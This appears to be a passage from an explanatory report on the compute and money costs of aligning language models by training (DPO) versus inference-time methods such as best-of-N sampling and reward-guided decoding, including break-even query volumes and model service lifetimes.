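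Random variation in scores adds to the work of testing. In Olmo 3's evaluations, scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points across repeated runs on the same model. Averaging nine runs would reduce that to about 0.5. The developer also has to retest abilities that the training was not supposed to change. Lambert cites an early report from Alibaba's Qwen team that DPO improved its models' human preference ratings but lowered their benchmark scores.

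Staff may cost more than all of this. An engineer who costs the company $300,000 a year (again an invented figure) costs $25,000 a month, which would pay for about 200 runs of TPO's DPO baseline.

### What inference-time methods also have to buy

Some of these costs don't count toward F because a developer who chooses an inference-time method also pays them. Best-of-N needs a reward model trained on preference data. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the 64,000 pairs takes about 6,100 PFLOP, or $10 at 40% utilization, so nearly all of the reward model's cost is in the data. DPO can train directly on the same data.

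Training and best-of-N both need safety tests. Training can change how the model answers any prompt, so the developer has to test widely. Best-of-N leaves the model's abilities intact because it chooses among answers the model could already give, but the developer still has to test for bad choices caused by a flawed reward model.

The table compares two small projects. The figures for data, testing, staff and the inference-time experiments are invented.

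| Cost | DPO | Inference-time method |
|---|---|---|
| 64,000 human comparisons | $64,000 | $64,000 |
| Reward-model training | $0 | $10 |
| Experiments and failed runs | $12,000 | $1,000 |
| Final training run | $120 | $0 |
| Safety testing | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Staff | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $196,120 | $130,010 |

F is the difference, about $66,000, so it excludes two-thirds of the DPO total. Doubling the price of the comparisons would not change F. But if the inference-time method could use a free public reward model while the training run needed new human data, F would include the full $64,000 for the data and come to about $130,000.

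TPO uses 9.16 PFLOP more per query than the trained model, and at 40% utilization that extra compute costs about 1.5 cents. With F at $66,000, the break-even volume is about 4.4 million queries, compared with about 8,000 when the calculation counted only the training run. A service with one query per second would break even in 51 days instead of a little over two hours. If TPO's utilization were 10%, the extra compute would cost 6 cents per query and the break-even volume would fall to about 1.1 million.

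## What sampling and scoring several answers adds to each query

Best-of-N skips TPO's rounds of criticism and rewriting, so it needs less computation for the same number of answers. It still multiplies the computation for every query, and most of the extra goes into answers the user never sees.

### The cost of sixteen answers

Suppose the developer in the running example uses best-of-16. The total is about 1.45 PFLOP per query:

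- Reading the prompt once takes 0.07 PFLOP.
- Writing 16 answers takes 16 × 0.07 = 1.12 PFLOP.
- Scoring 16 answers takes 16 × 0.016 = 0.26 PFLOP, because the reward model reads the prompt along with each answer.

An ordinary answer takes 0.14 PFLOP, and best-of-16 takes about 10 times as much. The multiple is below 16 because the policy model reads the prompt only once, and all 16 drafts start from the same key-value cache. If the system reread the prompt for every draft, best-of-16 would take almost 18 times as much compute as an ordinary answer.

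Sampling and scoring several answers takes 1.31 PFLOP more per query than generating one ordinary answer. The DPO run in the running example took 71,700 PFLOP, so the extra computation per query would add up to that amount after about 55,000 queries. For TPO, the equivalent figure was about 8,000 queries, though that estimate assumed longer texts.

Scoring makes up a smaller share of the extra cost than of the extra operations, because the reward model reads finished text, which uses the chip more efficiently than writing does. If writing runs at 10% utilization and scoring at 40%, on an H100 at $2.35 an hour, the extra writing costs about 0.69 cents per query and the scoring 0.04 cents. Scoring is then a fifth of the extra operations but 6% of the extra cost. At 0.73 cents per query, the developer would need about 9 million queries to recover the $66,000 fixed cost of the small project described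 earlier.

### How the multiple changes

Let α be the answer's share of all the tokens in an ordinary query. The cost of best-of-N, as a multiple of an ordinary answer, is

multiple = 1 + (N − 1) × α + N × (reward-model size / policy-model size)

In the running example, this is 1 + 15 × 0.5 + 16 × 8/70, or 10.3. The table varies one quantity at a time and keeps the prompt at 500 tokens.

| N | Answer length | Reward model | Extra PFLOP per query | Multiple |
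|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 500 tokens | 8 billion | 1.31 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 500 tokens | 8 billion | 0.27 | 3.0 |
| 64 | 500 tokens | 8 billion | 5.43 | 39.8 |
| 16 | 100 tokens | 8 billion | 0.36 | 5.3 |
| 16 | 2,000 tokens | 8 billion | 4.84 | 14.8 |
| 16 | 500 tokens | 70 billion | 3.29 | 24.5 |

The multiple is lower when answers are short, because the shared prompt makes up more of the work. A reward model as large as the policy model uses more compute than the sampling does, at 2.24 PFLOP against 1.19, because it rereads the prompt with every answer. The reward model can also cache the prompt if the prompt comes before the answer in its input, which would cut scoring in the running example from 0.26 to 0.14 PFLOP.

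### How long scoring takes in practice

In *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) timed best-of-N on 500 competition mathematics problems, using reward models with about 8 billion parameters and policy models of three sizes.

| Policy model | Scoring time as a share of generation time | Reward-model size as a share of policy-model size |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 101% | 114% |
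| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 11% |

The scoring shares here come from the total times Yuan and colleagues report. Their row for reward-model time lists 33.5%, 29.4% and 9.1%, but those figures match the same times divided by the total for a slower method.

Scoring's share shrinks because the reward model does the same amount of work whichever model generated the answer, while a larger policy model needs more computation to generate each token. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the measured share is almost exactly the ratio of the two models' sizes. Scoring should be faster than that, because chips process finished text more efficiently than they generate new text. The team probably slowed scoring down by using a more general library for it, while generating answers with vLLM, which is built for fast generation.

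Scoring time also depends on the design of the reward model. Yuan and colleagues' reward model compares the probabilities that two models assign to an answer, one trained to tell good answers from bad and one without that training. Running both doubles the scoring time, to 22% of generation time for the 70-billion-parameter policy and 142% for the 8-billion-parameter one. They found that they could often drop the second model with little or no loss of accuracy.

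### What the extra answers buy

If no two answers get the same score, the best of N drafts outscores, on average, N/(N + 1) of the answers the model might have given. That share is 80% for best-of-4 and 94% for best-of-16. Going from 16 drafts to 64 takes four times as much computation and raises the share only to 98.5%.

Researchers also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far best-of-N moves the distribution of answers from the original model's. They divide each answer's probability under best-of-N by its probability under the original model, take the logarithm, and average the result over the answers that best-of-N returns. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same.

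The ratio depends only on how an answer ranks. Take an answer that outscores a share u of everything the model might write. Best-of-N returns it if one draft is that answer and the other N − 1 all score lower, which makes it N × u^(N−1) times as likely as before. With N = 16, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely, and a middling one about 2,000 times less likely. Over the winning answers, log u averages −1/N, so the average of log(N × u^(N−1)) gives

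divergence ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

where log is the natural logarithm. The two sides are equal when no two drafts tie, and repeated answers make the divergence smaller.

| N | Average share of answers outscored | Bound on divergence | Extra PFLOP per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 | 1.31 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 5.43 |
| 256 | 99.6% | 4.55 | 21.9 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 | 85.9 |

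Doubling the number of drafts, N, adds less than 0.7 to the bound but roughly doubles the extra cost. Going from 16 to 1,000 drafts raises the extra cost about 66-fold but the bound only about threefold.

Accuracy can level off even sooner. Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.2% with a single answer and 71.8% when Yuan and colleagues' best reward model chose from four. It scored 71.2% with 16 answers and 72.2% with 64. Random error on 500 problems is about 2 points, so there is no clear gain beyond four answers. Mistral 7B kept improving, from 9.6% with one answer to 18.6% with four, 24.4% with 16 and 28.8% with 64. A weak model rarely writes a correct answer, so it has more to gain from extra attempts.

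The number of drafts needed to match a trained model is therefore uncertain, and the break-even volume depends heavily on it. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) put practical values of N at 4 to 128 but say that matching the best training methods may take 1,000 to 60,000 drafts. The DPO run in the running example would pay for itself after about 830 queries at N = 1,000 and after 14 at N = 60,000.

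Memory is also a problem at these values. In a common design for a 70-billion-parameter model, the key-value cache takes about a third of a megabyte per token. Sixteen answers of 500 tokens each fill 2.6 gigabytes, but 1,000 such answers fill 164 gigabytes, more than the model's weights. The system then has to spread the answers over several more chips or generate them in batches.

### When more answers make quality worse

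Best-of-N can also lead to over-optimization. The more answers the reward model scores, the more likely it is to give one of them a high score by mistake. Out of thousands of answers to the warfarin question, the highest-scoring one might be polished and confident but leave out the warning.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how this limits N. They compare best-of-N with a policy that reliably gives good answers, and show that the average shortfall in true quality is at most about

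R × C × log(R/ε) / N + ε × √N

leaving out constant factors. R is the highest possible reward. C measures how rarely the original model writes the kind of answer the better policy would give, and ε is the typical error of the reward model on the original model's answers. The part divided by N shrinks as more drafts make it likelier that at least one is good. The part with √N grows as the system picks more and more unusual answers, on which the reward model may be badly wrong.

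The N that balances the two grows roughly as (1/ε)^(2/3), so cutting the reward model's error to a tenth would justify only about 4.6 times as many drafts. The formula is an upper limit, so a given system may do better, but Huang and colleagues constructed cases in which the loss does grow with √N.

They then tested best-of-N with 8,192 drafts, using four public reward models. The table gives the relative change in accuracy compared with a single answer. GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and MATH is a harder set.

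| Policy model and task | 1.4-billion reward model | 2-billion | 3-billion | 8-billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |
| Phi-3-Mini, MATH | +3.3% | +15.4% | +41.7% | +21.7% |
| Mistral 7B, MATH | −20.1% | +47.5% | +133.1% | +102.1% |

In the running example, 8,192 drafts would take about 704 PFLOP per query, the compute of 5,000 ordinary answers. With the smallest reward model, three of the four combinations would have used that much compute and done worse than a single answer. A larger reward model isn't always better, since the 3-billion-parameter one beat the 8-billion-parameter one on MATH with both policies.

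A program can check the answers to these tasks, so the fall in accuracy is easy to see. For medical caution or politeness, the developer might see only the rising scores unless people also judged the answers.

Huang and colleagues propose a safer way to choose among the answers. Their method sets a threshold based on all the scores and picks at random among the answers above it, favoring those with higher scores. With the smallest reward model, it raised Phi-3-Mini's GSM8K accuracy by 0.9%, while best-of-N lowered it by 5.6%. With the largest, it raised accuracy by 12.4%, slightly less than best-of-N did. The method protects against a poor reward model, but it still requires generating many answers to set the threshold.

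### Choosing N from past answers

A developer can avoid some of the waste by finding the number of samples at which quality peaks. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how to do this without running best-of-N on live traffic. They start from a log with one answer per prompt and a measure of its actual quality, such as a user's rating.

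For each logged prompt, the model generates extra answers, and the reward model scores them to estimate u, the fraction of answers that score below the logged one. Best-of-N is then about N × u^(N−1) times as likely as a single sample to return the logged answer. Weighting the real ratings by this number estimates quality under best-of-N, and the same extra answers work for every N under consideration. A correction based on predicted ratings makes the estimate less noisy.

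The developer can pick the number of answers, N, with the highest estimated quality. Schweisthal and colleagues also offer a more cautious rule, which picks the N whose plausible range of improvement over a single answer has the highest lower end, or a single answer if no lower end is above zero. In tests on GSM8K with a small Qwen model and a weak reward model, always sampling 256 answers often gave worse results than sampling one. The cautious rule made fewer harmful choices than picking the highest estimate.

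The extra answers add a fixed amount of compute to the inference-time method. For 1,000 logged prompts in the running example, writing 63 more answers to each and scoring all 64 would take about 5,500 PFLOP. If the developer then cut N from 64 to 16, each query would take 4.13 PFLOP less, and the savings would equal the compute used for the test after about 1,330 queries.

### Giving more samples to harder prompts

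Using the same number of drafts for every prompt also wastes some of them. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) gives the example of two prompts, one where 95% of drafts are good and one where only 5% are. With 25 drafts each, the expected number of prompts that get a good answer is 1.72. If the system tries 10 drafts on each and gives the other 30 to a prompt that still lacks a good one, the expected number rises to 1.87. Ten drafts for the easy prompt and 25 for the hard one would also give 1.72, using 35 drafts instead of 50.

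The AdaBoN method applies this idea to reward scores, which have no clear line between good and bad. It takes a batch of prompts and divides 75% of the samples equally among them. From the resulting scores, it estimates the spread for each prompt and how much another sample would probably raise the best score. It then assigns the remaining samples one by one to the prompt with the largest expected gain. The calculation takes about a tenth of a second, and the policy model generates answers in only two rounds.

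Raman and colleagues tested AdaBoN on batches of five prompts with an average of 120 samples per prompt, using 12 pairs of policy and reward models. In the typical batch, it beat an equal split of the same samples 54% to 62% of the time, depending on the pair. They also report that it did about as well as equal splits that used 20% more samples.

The 20% figure may be too high. The measure behind it adds up the probabilities of at least tying with each possible equal split, and AdaBoN's median was around 150. But chance can push this sum above 120 even without adaptive sampling. On a single prompt, plain best-of-120 would score about 131 against fresh samples.

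If the 20% figure holds here, AdaBoN would match best-of-16 with about 13.3 samples per query, reducing the extra compute from 1.31 to 1.08 PFLOP. However, Raman and colleagues tested much larger budgets, of 80 to 160 samples per prompt. At N = 16, the method would have only 12 scores to estimate each prompt's spread, leaving an average of four samples per prompt to allocate across prompts.

### Stopping weak answers early

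Sun and colleagues save computation by abandoning answers that score poorly early on. In one of their examples, the user asks how to hack into a bank account. Partway through, a refusal scored 2.92 and an answer that began to explain the method scored −1.88. When complete, they scored 8.19 and −0.50. The system could have dropped the harmful answer early without changing which answer it chose.

In one experiment, a model wrote 1,000 answers to one prompt, and each answer was scored after 256 tokens and again at the end. The early and final scores were clearly related. Stopping every answer whose early score fell below a perfectly chosen cut-off would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and kept the best answer, but choosing that cut-off requires knowing in advance which answer will score highest.

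Speculative rejection starts many more answers than the chip's memory could hold at full length. When memory is about to run out, the reward model scores the unfinished answers, and the system drops a set fraction of them, lowest scores first. It repeats this until the remaining answers are complete. Unlike guided decoding, speculative rejection never changes which tokens the policy model picks.

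Ordinary best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match the reward scores that speculative rejection reached on one GPU in similar time. Speculative rejection would probably save less on a busy service, because part of its gain comes from filling memory that best-of-N leaves idle early on, and a busy service can already fill much of that memory with other users' answers.

In a simpler version applied to the running example, the policy model generates the first 100 tokens of 16 answers, the reward model scores them, and the system finishes only the four with the highest scores. The policy model generates 3,200 tokens in total instead of 8,000. The reward model scores the unfinished answers as well as the four complete ones, but it processes less text overall.

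| Method | Extra PFLOP per query | Break-even with the DPO run |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 1.31 | 55,000 queries |
| AdaBoN, if it saves as much at N = 16 | 1.08 | 67,000 queries |
| 16 answers, cut to 4 after 100 tokens | 0.60 | 120,000 queries |
| Best-of-8 | 0.62 | 116,000 queries |

Early stopping cuts the extra cost by more than half, but plain best-of-8 costs about the same as that reduced amount. Early stopping is worthwhile only if the four answers it keeps usually include one better than the best of eight complete answers. An answer to the warfarin question might not reach the warning until after token 100, and the early score would then barely reflect it. If the early scores are reliable enough, the extra cost falls from 0.73 to about 0.29 cents per query, and the break-even volume for the $66,000 project rises from 9 million to about 23 million queries.

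## What guided decoding adds to each query

Guided decoding generates one answer and uses a scorer to help choose its tokens, whereas best-of-N generates several answers and throws most of them away. The computation the scorer adds depends on how often it runs and how much text it processes each time.

### One step of guided decoding

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, describe a simple version. At each step, the system takes the k most probable next tokens, adds each one in turn to the text so far, and has an ordinary reward model score each result. It then computes

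total = log of the token's probability + w × reward score

where w sets how strongly the reward counts. The system either picks the token with the highest total or samples among the k tokens, favoring higher totals.

Suppose the warfarin user has asked her question and the policy model is about to write its first word. With w = 1.5 and invented scores, three of the candidates might look like this:

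| Next token | Probability | Log of probability | Reward score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | −0.69 | −1.0 | −2.19 |
| It | 20% | −1.61 | 0.2 | −1.31 |
| No | 10% | −2.30 | 1.0 | −0.80 |

Without guidance, "Yes" is the most likely opening. With guidance, "No" wins, and the process starts again for the second word.

Khanov and colleagues used k = 10 and found that k = 40 did little better. On a 7-billion-parameter model, their method raised the average reward by about 20% compared with always taking the most probable token. The same reward model guided the decoding and scored the answers, which may inflate the gain, but GPT-4 also rated the guided answers at least as good as the unguided ones in 64% of comparisons.

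### Rereading the text or reusing earlier work

In the running example, scoring ten candidates for each of an answer's 500 tokens takes 5,000 calls to the 8-billion-parameter reward model. If the model reprocesses the prompt and the unfinished answer on every call, it processes about 750 tokens each time on average. The total is 60 PFLOP per query, as much compute as generating 430 ordinary answers.

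The scorer can avoid nearly all of this by keeping a key-value cache, as the policy model does. Each call then processes only the candidate token. After choosing a token, the system keeps that candidate's cache entries and drops those of the other nine. The extra compute falls to about 0.09 PFLOP, less than one ordinary answer takes and far below the 1.31 PFLOP of best-of-16.

Running a scorer on fewer steps may reduce the added time by a smaller proportion than the number of scorer calls. *Length Value Model* (2026), which uses a scorer to steer answer length, reports that decoding took 4.55 times as long with the scorer running at every step, even though the system cached its earlier work and scored all candidates in one call. Skipping the scorer whenever the policy model put nearly all its probability on one next token left it running on 19.5% of steps and cut decoding time to 1.9 times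 the ordinary figure.

Such measurements don't translate directly into money. As *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) points out, the cost per token falls as more users share each step. Scoring ten candidates may add little time on a lightly loaded chip, because they share one fetch of the scorer's weights, but on a busy chip it takes up capacity that could have served other users.

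### Rating every next token in one pass

Ordinary reward models learn from complete answers, so their scores can be very inaccurate for an answer that so far reads only "No". Some methods avoid this by having the policy model finish the answer for every candidate before scoring it. In the running example, the policy model would have to write 1.25 million tokens to produce a 500-token answer. That would take 175 PFLOP, not counting the scoring.

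Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, instead train a scorer that works like a language model. It reads the text so far once and gives a probability to every possible next token, with higher probabilities for tokens that tend to appear in preferred answers. The system combines the two models' probabilities:

guided probability ∝ policy probability × (scorer probability)^(1/β)

A smaller β gives the scorer more influence. Generating each token takes one pass through each model, however many candidates there are. In the running example, an 8-billion-parameter scorer of this kind adds 0.016 PFLOP per query, about 11% of the compute for an ordinary answer.

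The scorer learns from the same preference pairs as an ordinary reward model. Training raises its total token score for the better answer relative to the worse one. Xu and colleagues report that their method matched DPO and that a 7-billion-parameter scorer could guide a 70-billion-parameter policy model.

They also combine several scorers, for example one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and adjust the weights for each user. Each additional scorer of this size would add 0.016 PFLOP per query. Without adjustable weights, a developer who wanted ten different balances would have to train ten versions of the policy model, which multiplies the one-time training compute.

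Replacing the full-sized scorer with a light scoring layer, or head, reduces the added computation further. *SyRuP* (2026) uses such a head to make models follow their standing instructions, and reports that the head alone raised the time per token by 4%. Adding a second signal, which requires running the policy model again for comparison, brought the time per token to 2.18 times that of ordinary decoding.

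### What the designs cost in practice

In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared several designs on the same task. Their own method, FaRMA, also rates all possible next tokens in one pass. Training alternates between teaching the scorer to prefer the better of two complete answers and teaching it to give an unfinished text the same score as the best next token.

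The policy model and the scorers were versions of Llama 3.2 1B, and the task was to summarize 100 Reddit posts. A separate reward model rated the summaries.

| Method | Policy calls per answer | Scorer calls per answer | Total time | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | – | 0 | 2 minutes | 0.98 |
| ARGS | 60 | 597 | 32 minutes | 1.46 |
| Controlled decoding | 60 | 603 | 29 minutes | 1.15 |
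| CARDS | 305 | 33 | 17 minutes | 1.73 |
| FaRMA | 53 | 53 | 5 minutes | 2.05 |
| DPO | – | 0 | 2 minutes | 2.08 |

The rewards have standard errors of 0.15 to 0.18, so FaRMA and DPO are too close to rank. FaRMA took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary sampling, a little more than the expected doubling for a scorer as large as the policy model. On a dialogue task, decoding with a scorer half the policy's size took 1.5 times as long as ordinary sampling.

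Controlled decoding uses a value function, a model that predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer. To train it, the developer has the policy model complete many partial answers and scores the results with an ordinary reward model. In principle, this training makes the value function a better guide on unfinished text, but it still needs one call per candidate, and here controlled decoding took almost as long as ARGS. It adds little time only if the value function is small. The value function's predictions also depend on how this policy model would continue the text, so a new policy model may require new training data.

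In CARDS, the policy model writes a short segment of text, the reward model scores it, and the system tries again if the score is too low. This needs few reward model calls, but the policy model wrote roughly five times as many tokens as the final answers contained. The developer sets the reward threshold, and raising it from 2.08 to 8.5 increased the total time from 17 to 78 minutes and the average reward from 1.73 to 2.60.

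Segment scoring assumes that a good beginning leads to a good answer. In Sun and colleagues' early-stopping experiment, early scores correlated with final ones. But for responses longer than 128 tokens, *TreeBoN* (2024) reports little correlation between the score of the first third and the final score, even when that third ended at a natural break.

### What it costs to train the scorer

Rashid and colleagues argue that a reward model is cheaper to train than a policy model of the same size, because DPO must also run a frozen reference copy. Their reported training times point the other way once the number of chips enters the count:

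| Task | FaRMA scorer | DPO with an adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 4.7 GPU-hours | 2.5 GPU-hours |
| Dialogue | 7.3 GPU-hours | 2.5 GPU-hours |
| UltraFeedback | 5.9 GPU-hours | 3.7 GPU-hours |

The scorers finished training sooner, but each run used four chips while DPO used one. DPO therefore took less compute to train, and it also took less to run, so its total was lower at any number of queries.

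This is partly because DPO trained only a low-rank adapter, which cuts its computation from about 8 operations per parameter per token to about 6, the same as fully training a reward model. Splitting a small model over four chips probably also wasted some time. Using a scorer reduces training computation mainly when the scorer is much smaller than the policy model. In the running example, training an 8-billion-parameter scorer on the 64,000 pairs takes 6,100 PFLOP, while running DPO on the policy model takes 71,700.

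### Steering by the difference between two small models

A developer can also align a small model and use the change in its behavior to steer a large one. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, derive the rule:

guided probability ∝ large model's probability × (aligned small model's probability / original small model's probability)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1 and alignment made the small model twice as likely to begin with "No", the rule also doubles the weight of "No" in the large model. Zhu and colleagues then train this change into the large model. A system that instead applied the rule while generating text would need two small-model passes per token.

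Guided decoding with two 1-billion-parameter models would add 0.004 PFLOP per query in the running example, about 3% of the compute for an ordinary answer. Aligning one of them with DPO on the 64,000 preference pairs would take about 1,000 PFLOP.

Some behaviors need no training. *DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026) ran a 0.6-billion-parameter model under two prompts, one asking for brevity and one for thorough checking, and used the difference to steer a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The small model's two passes added about 4% to the operations per token, but the large model wrote 31% fewer reasoning tokens. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points. On a sample of 14 problems, the average time fell from 156 to 119 seconds.

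Guided decoding therefore used less compute per query than the unsteered model. A model trained to be equally brief would save only a few percent more, the share that the small model uses. Most alignment goals don't shorten the text this much, and a careful answer to the warfarin question may well be longer than a careless one.

### Guiding diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in any order. To guide one, the system provisionally fills the remaining blanks and scores the result with a reward model. It then runs a backward pass through the reward model to compute how changing each token's probability would affect the score. The system usually repeats these steps after filling each blank.

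In *FastGuide*, Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026) tested guided decoding on two diffusion models and three benchmarks, with a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model. Plain guidance took 3.5 to 4.4 times as long per answer as unguided best-of-4, while their faster method took 0.9 to 1.3 times as long.

FastGuide computes the guidance once for a group of eight blanks. It still fills them one by one and updates the language model's probabilities after each, because guidance makes it more likely that two words chosen at the same time won't fit together. To save time, it updates the probabilities only at positions near the word it just filled in and the next blank. It leaves a blank for later if no word has a probability of at least 50%.

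These ratios compare the time per generated answer. Both guided and unguided decoding generated four answers to each prompt and kept the best. Plain guidance took 14 to 18 times as long as generating a single unguided answer, and FastGuide took 3.5 to 5.3 times as long.

Plain guidance looks even worse when both methods get roughly the same chip time. With the Dream model on JudgeBench, one guided answer took 37 seconds and had an average reward of 0.08. Four unguided answers took 43 seconds, and the best of the four averaged 1.52. The best of four unguided answers also beat the average guided answer in the other five combinations of model and benchmark, in roughly the same time. A single FastGuide answer took about as long as an unguided one and scored 0.06 to 0.74 points higher on average.

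FastGuide is fast partly because it fills several blanks per step, while the unguided baseline fills one at a time. An unguided system could also write faster, but the simple method that Thaker and colleagues tried lowered quality sharply. Guidance takes longer with a larger reward model. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a second chip, an answer took 88 seconds with plain guidance and 18 with FastGuide, compared with 11 without guidance.

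### Cheap and expensive guidance in the running example

The table applies the designs for ordinary language models to the running example. It subtracts the compute used to train the scorer from the DPO run's 71,700 PFLOP. It also assumes that every design works as well as DPO, although the evidence doesn't establish this for all of them.

| Design | Extra PFLOP per query | Scorer training, PFLOP | Break-even with DPO |
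|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the answer for each of 10 candidates | 195 | 6,100 | 340 queries |
| ARGS, rereading the text | 60 | 6,100 | 1,100 queries |
| Best-of-16, for comparison | 1.31 | 6,100 | 50,000 queries |
| Segment scoring, writing 5 times the text | 0.33 | 6,100 | 200,000 queries |
| ARGS, with a cache | 0.088 | 6,100 | 750,000 queries |
| One-pass scorer, 8 billion | 0.016 | 6,100 | 4.1 million queries |
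| Value function, 1 billion, 10 candidates | 0.011 | 16,500 | 5 million queries |
| Two small models, 1 billion each | 0.004 | 1,000 | 18 million queries |

The value function is small but costs more to train than the one-pass scorer, because the policy model has to generate 64,000 answers for it to learn from and the developer needs an ordinary reward model to score them.

ARGS with rereading costs about 10 cents per query at 40% utilization, so the $66,000 project would pay for itself after about 670,000 queries. Scoring would occupy one H100 for about 150 seconds per answer. If the policy model ran on two other chips that sat idle during scoring, the cost would roughly triple.

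The one-pass scorer generates no text, but it has to process the answer token by token. At 10% utilization for the answer and 40% for the prompt, it costs about 0.007 cents per query, so the project would need about a billion queries to recover its cost.

That figure holds only if a small scorer is good enough. In Rashid and colleagues' dialogue test, guidance with the half-size scorer earned an average reward of 1.41, compared with 1.80 with the full-size one, 1.73 for DPO and 1.18 without guidance. If the running example needed a 70-billion-parameter scorer to match DPO, guidance would add 0.14 PFLOP per query and the scorer would take about 53,800 PFLOP to train. The break-even point, measured in computation, would then fall from 4.1 million queries to about 128,000.

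## Query volume and model lifetime

Whether training pays for itself depends on how many queries the model gets each day and how long it stays in service. Suppose a company would have to spend $1 million more to train a behavior in than to set up best-of-16. This is an illustrative fixed cost, about 15 times that of the small project described earlier. At 20% utilization and $2.35 per GPU-hour, the 1.31 PFLOP that best-of-16 adds to each query costs about $0.0043. The break-even volume is then

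$1,000,000 / $0.0043 ≈ 232 million queries

The table shows how long a service takes to break even at different levels of traffic, including when fixed costs are ten times lower or higher.

| Queries per day | Fixed cost $100,000 | Fixed cost $1 million | Fixed cost $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.4 years | 64 years | 635 years |
| 100,000 | 232 days | 6.4 years | 64 years |
| 1 million | 23 days | 232 days | 6.4 years |
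| 10 million | 2.3 days | 23 days | 232 days |
| 100 million | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| 1 billion | 33 minutes | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days |

Errors in the other terms matter little for services far from break-even. At the earlier estimate of 0.73 cents per query, which assumed lower utilization for writing, the break-even volume falls to about 137 million queries. The service with 10,000 queries a day would still need 37 years to reach it. For services near the middle of the table, a change of that size can determine which approach costs less.

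### Why token totals overstate queries

In his *I/O 2026* speech, Google's chief executive put the company's usage at over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or roughly 107 trillion a day (Pichai, 2026). At the running example's 1,000 tokens per query, that would be 107 billion queries a day, about 13 for every person on Earth.

The real number of queries must be far lower, because many tasks use much more text than an ordinary query. Coding agents, for example, work through a task in many steps. If an agent calls the model 50 times, starting with 10,000 tokens of text and adding 2,000 at each step, the task uses about 3 million tokens, counting everything the model rereads. About 3,000 ordinary queries would use the same number. Google's internal developer tools alone process over 3 trillion tokens a day. Long documents, images and video also add tokens without adding queries.

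Using more tokens per query doesn't always increase the extra compute, either. With a 9,500-token prompt and the usual 500-token answer, a query uses ten times as many tokens as in the running example. But all 16 drafts share the prompt, so if both the policy model and the reward model cache it, best-of-16 adds about 1.33 PFLOP per query, almost the same as before. Breaking even therefore takes nearly as many queries as in the running example, and about ten times as many tokens.

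Pichai said that over 375 Google customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the past year. A customer at that threshold would average 2.7 million queries a day at 1,000 tokens each, enough to recover $1 million in 85 days. At 10,000 tokens each, mostly in the prompt, it would average 270,000 queries a day and need more than two years to recover the same amount.

User numbers give a rough lower estimate of query volume for the biggest services. The Gemini app, Google's chatbot, has over 900 million monthly users. If each sent just one request a week, the app would get about 129 million queries a day. If a single model answered them all, a $1 million training project would pay for itself in less than two days.

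### How long a model version lasts

A developer can turn the break-even volume into a traffic requirement:

required queries per day = break-even volume / days served

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) announced GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026. In September, Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reported that the model would leave those products on October 14, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reprints OpenAI's notices, confirms that it did. GPT-5.5 had been in ChatGPT for 174 days. A model would need about 133,000 queries a day to recover a fixed cost of $100,000 in that time, 1.3 million a day to recover $1 million, and 13 million a day to recover $10 million.

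Other recent versions were available in ChatGPT for a similarly short time. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) gives the retirement dates for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. OpenAI keeps models available for longer through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses, and lists the planned shutdown dates on its deprecations page. The table counts the lifetimes of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from the dates in their API names.

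| Version | Days in ChatGPT | Queries per day to recover $1 million | Days in the API | Queries per day to recover $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 190 | 1.2 million | 491 | 473,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 118 | 2.0 million | 504 | 460,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 174 | 1.3 million | No shutdown date listed | – |

OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and retired it about six months later, on June 12, according to a notice reprinted in Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026). Some API models last much longer. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o is due to shut down in January 2027, after 891 days.

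A model is usually in service for longer than it receives full traffic, because versions overlap. GPT-5.5 went to paying subscribers first. A lighter version, GPT-5.5 Instant, became ChatGPT's default in May, and Quartz (2026) reported that paying users could keep GPT-5.3 for another three months. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9. In the OpenAI forum thread *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*, ShaggyBeats complained about being moved to the new model. A reply explained that GPT-5.6 Sol now ran the settings with more reasoning, while GPT-5.5 Instant still handled everyday answers. If a developer had trained a behavior into only the reasoning version, and that version lost its traffic on July 9, the developer would have had 77 days to recover the cost, which would have required 3 million queries a day.

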